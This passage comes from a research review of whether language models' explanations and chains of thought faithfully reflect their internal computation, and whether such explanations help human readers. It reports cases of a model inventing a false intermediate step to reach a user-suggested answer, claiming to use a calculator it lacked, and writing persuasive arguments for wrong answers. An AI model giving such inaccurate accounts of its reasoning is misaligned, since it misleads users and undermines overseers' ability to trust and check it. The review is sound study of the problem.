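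Suppressing the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new answer. In a comparison case where the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, and the user's suggestion did not affect the final answer.

A hint test could also have revealed the user's influence in the first case, but the internal evidence shows how that influence worked. The model used the suggested answer to invent an intermediate result, so the chain of thought contained a false step as well as an omission.

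### What the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published come from those successes. The results therefore show that a model can misdescribe its method, but not how often it does.

Even a good graph is incomplete. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original network exactly, so the researchers add correction terms that they cannot interpret. They also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The graph for the cosine problem can therefore show how the model used the hint but not why the model attended to it. Later methods have begun to trace attention too.

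These gaps weaken negative findings more than positive ones. The evidence that Claude estimates the total and looks up the last digit is fairly strong. The evidence that it doesn't also carry a 1 is weaker, because the graph could have left that step out. In a third chain of thought, the model claimed to use a calculator that it didn't have. Lindsey and colleagues saw no sign of a real calculation, but they acknowledge that their method could have missed one.

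The labels are also interpretations. One of the "Texas" features, for instance, responds mainly to text about law and government in Texas. Two researchers could name the same features differently, and whether an explanation matches the computation might depend on those names.

### When a stated step matches an internal one

Some explanations match the model's internal computation. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure. Asked to name one other symptom to ask about, it chose visual disturbances. It explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

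The prompt did not contain the word "preeclampsia", but features representing the condition became active before the model answered. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed those features, the model's preferred question changed to one about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. The model had also represented gallbladder disease internally as a possible diagnosis.

A match like this shows that the model took the stated step on this prompt and that its answer depended on that step. Input attributions can't show this, because the diagnosis is not one of the inputs. Changing the inputs can't fully show it either, because a model that had only learned to associate high blood pressure in pregnancy with questions about eyesight might respond to every edit as a model that makes the diagnosis would. The experiment makes it unlikely that such an association alone explains this answer.

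Swapping one idea for another gives better evidence than suppressing one. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". If it first identifies the state, then replacing its internal "Texas" with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento". The replacement had that effect. Suppression can change an answer merely by disrupting the model, but disruption alone would be unlikely to produce the capital of California.

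The same prompt shows that an explanation can match part of the model's computation and still be incomplete. Besides the route through Texas, the graph has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The explanation "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would correctly describe the first route but leave out the direct connection. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes of this kind in almost every prompt they studied. If the model relied mostly on a direct connection to answer another question, the same sort of explanation could be badly misleading.

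An explanation can also omit how much each factor mattered. In the medical case, the pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. A doctor can't learn this from an explanation that the whole "presentation" suggests preeclampsia, even though that diagnosis was a real step in the model's computation.

A match also doesn't show that the model wrote the explanation because it had access to the step. Medical textbooks connect these symptoms to preeclampsia, so the model could have written the same sentence without information about its own computation. A better test would change the model's internal steps while keeping the answer the same, then check whether the explanation also changes. If the answer changed too, as it did from Austin to Sacramento, the model could work out a suitable new explanation just by reading its own answer.

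### Can models describe their own internals?

If models could report their internal steps reliably, researchers would not have to trace each one. The question is whether a model has what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing its own states that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you feel directly but others can only infer from your behaviour. It also describes a model that seemed to report one of its own configuration settings but in fact relied on surface cues available to any observer.

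Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, compared models trained to describe themselves with models trained to describe others. They ran patching experiments on Qwen3-8B with sentences like the one about Paris, and trained a copy of the model to predict whether each patch would change the output and what the new output would be. They also gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a hint attached and trained a copy to predict the effect of removing the hint. A Llama model of the same size received the same training. The figures are the share of predictions that were exactly right:

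| Model making predictions about Qwen3-8B | Outcome of patching | Effect of removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

On the patching task, training evidently matters far more than whether a model is explaining itself. Qwen was almost always wrong about its own internals without training, and an unrelated model did nearly as well as Qwen once both were trained. This suggests that ordinary explanations, which come from models without such training, rarely draw on usable knowledge of the internal computation.

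Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's lead over Llama as privileged access, but the lead may have a simpler explanation for hints, where it is largest. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by just answering the question. Llama would often give a different answer and so make a wrong prediction. Predicting Qwen's answers this way doesn't require any insight into how Qwen reaches them.

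In a third experiment, the models described what internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and Qwen scored 70.3. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, scored 77.0. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the describing model's internal states are to those of the model it describes. If that is correct, the advantage comes from a shared internal format and isn't unique to a model describing itself.

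The trained copy also describes the original model, whose weights stay fixed, rather than itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. A company could still use such a copy to quickly generate hypotheses about the original.

### Results from 2026

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested models without training them to describe their internals. Lindsey added the internal representation of a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes reported an injected concept and named it correctly, and they couldn't have learned it from their prompts because it wasn't in the text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, generally did best.

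However, models may be able to detect that something is unusual without introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from changes to their input. They suggest that the models detect anomalies in general. They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and found that classifiers given only the input did just as well.

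Naming the concept is open to a different objection, because injecting a concept can make a model more likely to write the corresponding word whether or not it has recognised anything. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) notes that another recent study did not clearly separate this effect from recognition, although the paper accepts Lindsey's experiment as a demonstration of privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes the overall results on privileged access as mixed.

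Explaining an answer also requires much more than noticing an implanted concept. To report how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to identify two parallel paths and what each contributed, then describe them instead of the school method, which its training text makes very likely. None of these experiments tested anything comparable. Li and colleagues expect trained self-descriptions to be useful for debugging, but say that in high-stakes cases people must always check the descriptions against more rigorous methods, such as direct measurements of the model's internals or counterfactual experiments.

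## Do people who read an explanation understand the model better?

Someone could read an accurate account of the two paths Claude used to add 36 and 59 and still not know what the model would do with 3,600 and 5,900. Experiments with people test whether explanations help readers predict what a model will do with new inputs.

### How the standard experiment works

In the standard experiment, people predict a model's answer to a related question, with or without seeing its explanation. The test by Mayne and colleagues is similar, but language models make the predictions. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader should predict that it will also answer that penguins can fly. The prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer, even though penguins can't fly.

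The condition without an explanation is essential because people can predict many of the model's answers on their own, for example by assuming that it is usually right or that it will answer similar questions the same way. Only the improvement over that condition is due to the explanation.

If people don't understand the model better after reading an explanation, the explanation may have been unfaithful, or they may have drawn the wrong conclusions from a faithful one. Studies with people can't separate these causes because they have mostly used whatever explanations the models wrote, without checking which were faithful. To test readers alone, researchers would need to give them a true statement of a rule the model is known to follow, as with the hypothetical model that refuses any request containing "bomb".

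### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The eagle example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* by Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), who extended this kind of test to free-text explanations. They gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for yes-or-no questions. One question was whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said it wasn't.

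The workers judged what answer, if any, each explanation implied for a new question. About 59% of the new questions had an implied answer, and the researchers dropped the rest. On the remaining questions, GPT-3.5 gave the answer the workers expected 77% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 81% to 84% of the time. The results were about the same for chains of thought and post-hoc explanations.

These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without one. As a different control, Chen and colleagues made the models argue for the answer they had not chosen, and the match between expected and actual answers fell from 83% to 38%. Readers' expectations clearly depended on the explanation. But a false explanation can make predictions worse than having none, so the drop doesn't measure how much a normal one helps.

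People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Among explanations of the same question, these ratings correlated at only about 0.02 with how well readers could predict the model. Agreement between raters was much higher, at about 0.38, so noisy ratings can't fully account for the low correlation. Trusting the most convincing explanation would apparently give a reader almost no help in predicting the model.

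### More confidence than accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to new questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Each new question changed an original question in one of seven ways, such as replacing a key term or adding a relevant fact.

Participants predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They seem to have seen each case twice, so familiarity may explain part of the rise. Even so, the explanations appear to have made people feel much better informed than they were.

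Explanations raised people's simulation accuracy by 6 percentage points when the new question included an added fact, but made no difference for one of the other methods and lowered accuracy by 2 points for another. The abstract's claim that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as for language models therefore overstates the human result.

The participants' written reasons suggest when explanations help. People did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the new question, but struggled when the question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned. Sometimes a convincing detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one participant noted that the explanation compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police work to be dangerous.

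Language models benefited far more than people from the same kind of explanation. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two judging models and by about 30 for the weaker one. Some of this gain may be an artefact, since the judging models could apparently decline to predict and may have done so less often once they had an explanation. But their predictions also matched the human ones only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for unrelated guesses. This is a reason for caution about studies that use models as readers, such as Mayne and colleagues' study, which found that explanations corrected 11% to 37% of prediction errors. The equivalent figure for the 28 volunteers is about 5%, although the tasks were different.

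### Can readers tell which steps depend on which?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell how a model uses its chain of thought, the text it produces on the way to an answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 school maths problems. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from each chain of thought and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the meaning changed, they concluded that the later sentence depended on the removed one.

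Eighty native English speakers with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. They could also see how the changed target would begin. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. A background in science or experience with AI made no significant difference.

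Answers that many participants agreed on weren't much more accurate either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time. Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate a chain of thought rather than take it at face value.

One example shows how demanding this test is. The problem is to find how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts its next sentence differently. An earlier sentence that restates the numbers in the problem looks like the more obvious choice, but removing it changes nothing because the model can still read the distance in the problem itself.

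Someone who chose the sentence with the numbers would be wrong about the effect of removing it, but might be right about the information the model used. Removing one sentence at a time misses redundant information, just as hiding one word at a time does. The test also counts any change in meaning, including a change in what the model discusses next. The test therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how a chain of thought would continue after an edit, which matters if they want to correct or monitor the chain of thought, but it doesn't show that they misunderstand which facts led to the answer.

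Participants scored higher on DeepSeek-R1's texts (38%) than on Qwen's (21%, which is below chance). The gap may partly reflect the particular questions used, since there were only about 25 for each model.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told three models to argue for a wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions. Raters scored how convincing the answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. The average score rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4's arguments, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5's.

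Only GPT-4's arguments had a sizeable effect. The initial ratings differed between the three models, which is puzzling because the raters were judging the same wrong answers and had not yet seen any argument. Differences between groups of raters may therefore be larger than the effect of the arguments. Some of the wrong answers were also quite reasonable, because the researchers had deliberately picked the second-best option. For example, GPT-3.5 argued for "trouble" as the answer to what the government sometimes has too much of.

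In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of right and wrong answers to 100 common-sense questions. Participants read an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both. The table shows how the average rating on a five-point scale differed from earlier ratings without any argument:

| Argument | Right answers, social questions | Right answers, general questions | Wrong answers, social questions | Wrong answers, general questions |
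|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less so. The gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers shrank from almost two points to about one. Palta and colleagues suggest that when somebody argues for an obvious answer, readers may infer that it is plausible but not certain.

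A simpler explanation is that the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. If the new participants avoided the ends of the scale, they would rate right answers lower and wrong answers higher regardless of the arguments. But this can't explain why they rated wrong answers almost a full point higher with an argument for them than with an argument against them, so GPT-4o's arguments clearly influenced people, even on questions they could judge for themselves.

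*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) reports a similar result from more than 200 participants. They trusted explanations of wrong answers, which were designed to persuade, almost as much as explanations of right ones. Researchers in all three studies asked for persuasive text, so the results show that explanations can mislead people, but not how often ordinary self-explanations do.

### Answers that readers can't check

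Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used more ordinary explanations. They showed high school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 participants, and each participant judged whether eight answers were correct. Participants who saw an explanation also said whether it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

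| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Said it helped them understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Post-hoc explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

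The last column is the most relevant to transparency. Participants found the post-hoc explanations more helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer than the chain of thought R1 wrote while producing that answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the post-hoc explanations and played no part in producing the answers. A reader's sense of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful.

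The results on trust are less clear. Palod and colleagues write that chains of thought and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their own figures this share was lower with the chain of thought (41.9%) and the post-hoc explanation (43.9%) than without an explanation (47.3%). Participants who read the chain of thought accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones, so on average they judged slightly better. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and most of the differences in false trust could be due to chance.

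### Would an agreement score help?

None of the human studies cited here showed readers a CC-SHAP score or any other measure of attribution agreement, so they provide no evidence about whether such a score would improve people's predictions or make their trust more accurate.

Readers seem unable to detect unfaithful explanations themselves, which is some reason to give them extra information. According to Palod and colleagues, an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw unfaithful explanations in isolation rated them as no less trustworthy than genuine ones. But extra information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Palod and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people a model's confidence in each answer made their trust better calibrated but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

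An agreement score would probably be less useful than a confidence score, since CC-SHAP did little better than chance at picking out faithful explanations. It could also do harm if people took "high self-consistency" as a sign of quality and relied more on the answer. A good experiment would give some participants real scores, some random scores and some no score. If real and random scores increased trust equally, people would be responding to seeing a score, whatever its value. The experiment should also measure whether people predict the model's answers to changed inputs more accurately, because trust alone doesn't show understanding.

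### Explanations as arguments to check

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations can be useful even when their faithfulness is doubtful. They suggest that readers evaluate an explanation as an argument, and that in high-stakes settings the model should only give arguments. In medicine, for example, a model could list the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

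They also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to contradict this. The two claims are compatible if they apply to different kinds of statement. A doctor can check whether a patient's platelet count is low and whether this supports a diagnosis, regardless of how the model arrived at that diagnosis. But if the model writes that it would have given a different diagnosis without the platelet count, the doctor can't check this in the patient's record. That statement has to be faithful if the doctor is going to rely on it, for instance to decide whether the model can be used when the test is unavailable.

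The evidence on whether arguments for both sides help people is mixed. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw only the answer. In Palta and colleagues' study, seeing both sides lowered the ratings of right answers by about 0.7 points and hardly changed those of wrong ones, so the two became harder to tell apart. The results may differ because most people can already answer the common-sense questions in Palta's study, so an argument against an obvious answer mainly introduces doubt. Few high school graduates can solve the science problems in Palod's study, so they may have more to gain from the arguments.

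A smaller comparison in Palod and colleagues' results fits this account. When participants said they might be able to solve a problem with more time, they judged 64% of answers correctly with both arguments and 47% with none. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did better without any explanation (80% compared with 62%), though there were few such cases.

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that expertise affects what readers find convincing. For example, a doctor may notice a flaw in a medical explanation that persuades a patient. Treating explanations as arguments therefore seems most promising when readers know enough to check the claims but have not already made up their minds. The paper argues for this approach without reporting an experiment, and recommends testing it by comparing people's decisions with and without explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that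 self-explanations are not enough for systems that make high-stakes decisions without human oversight, which they say need monitoring and stronger guarantees of reliability.
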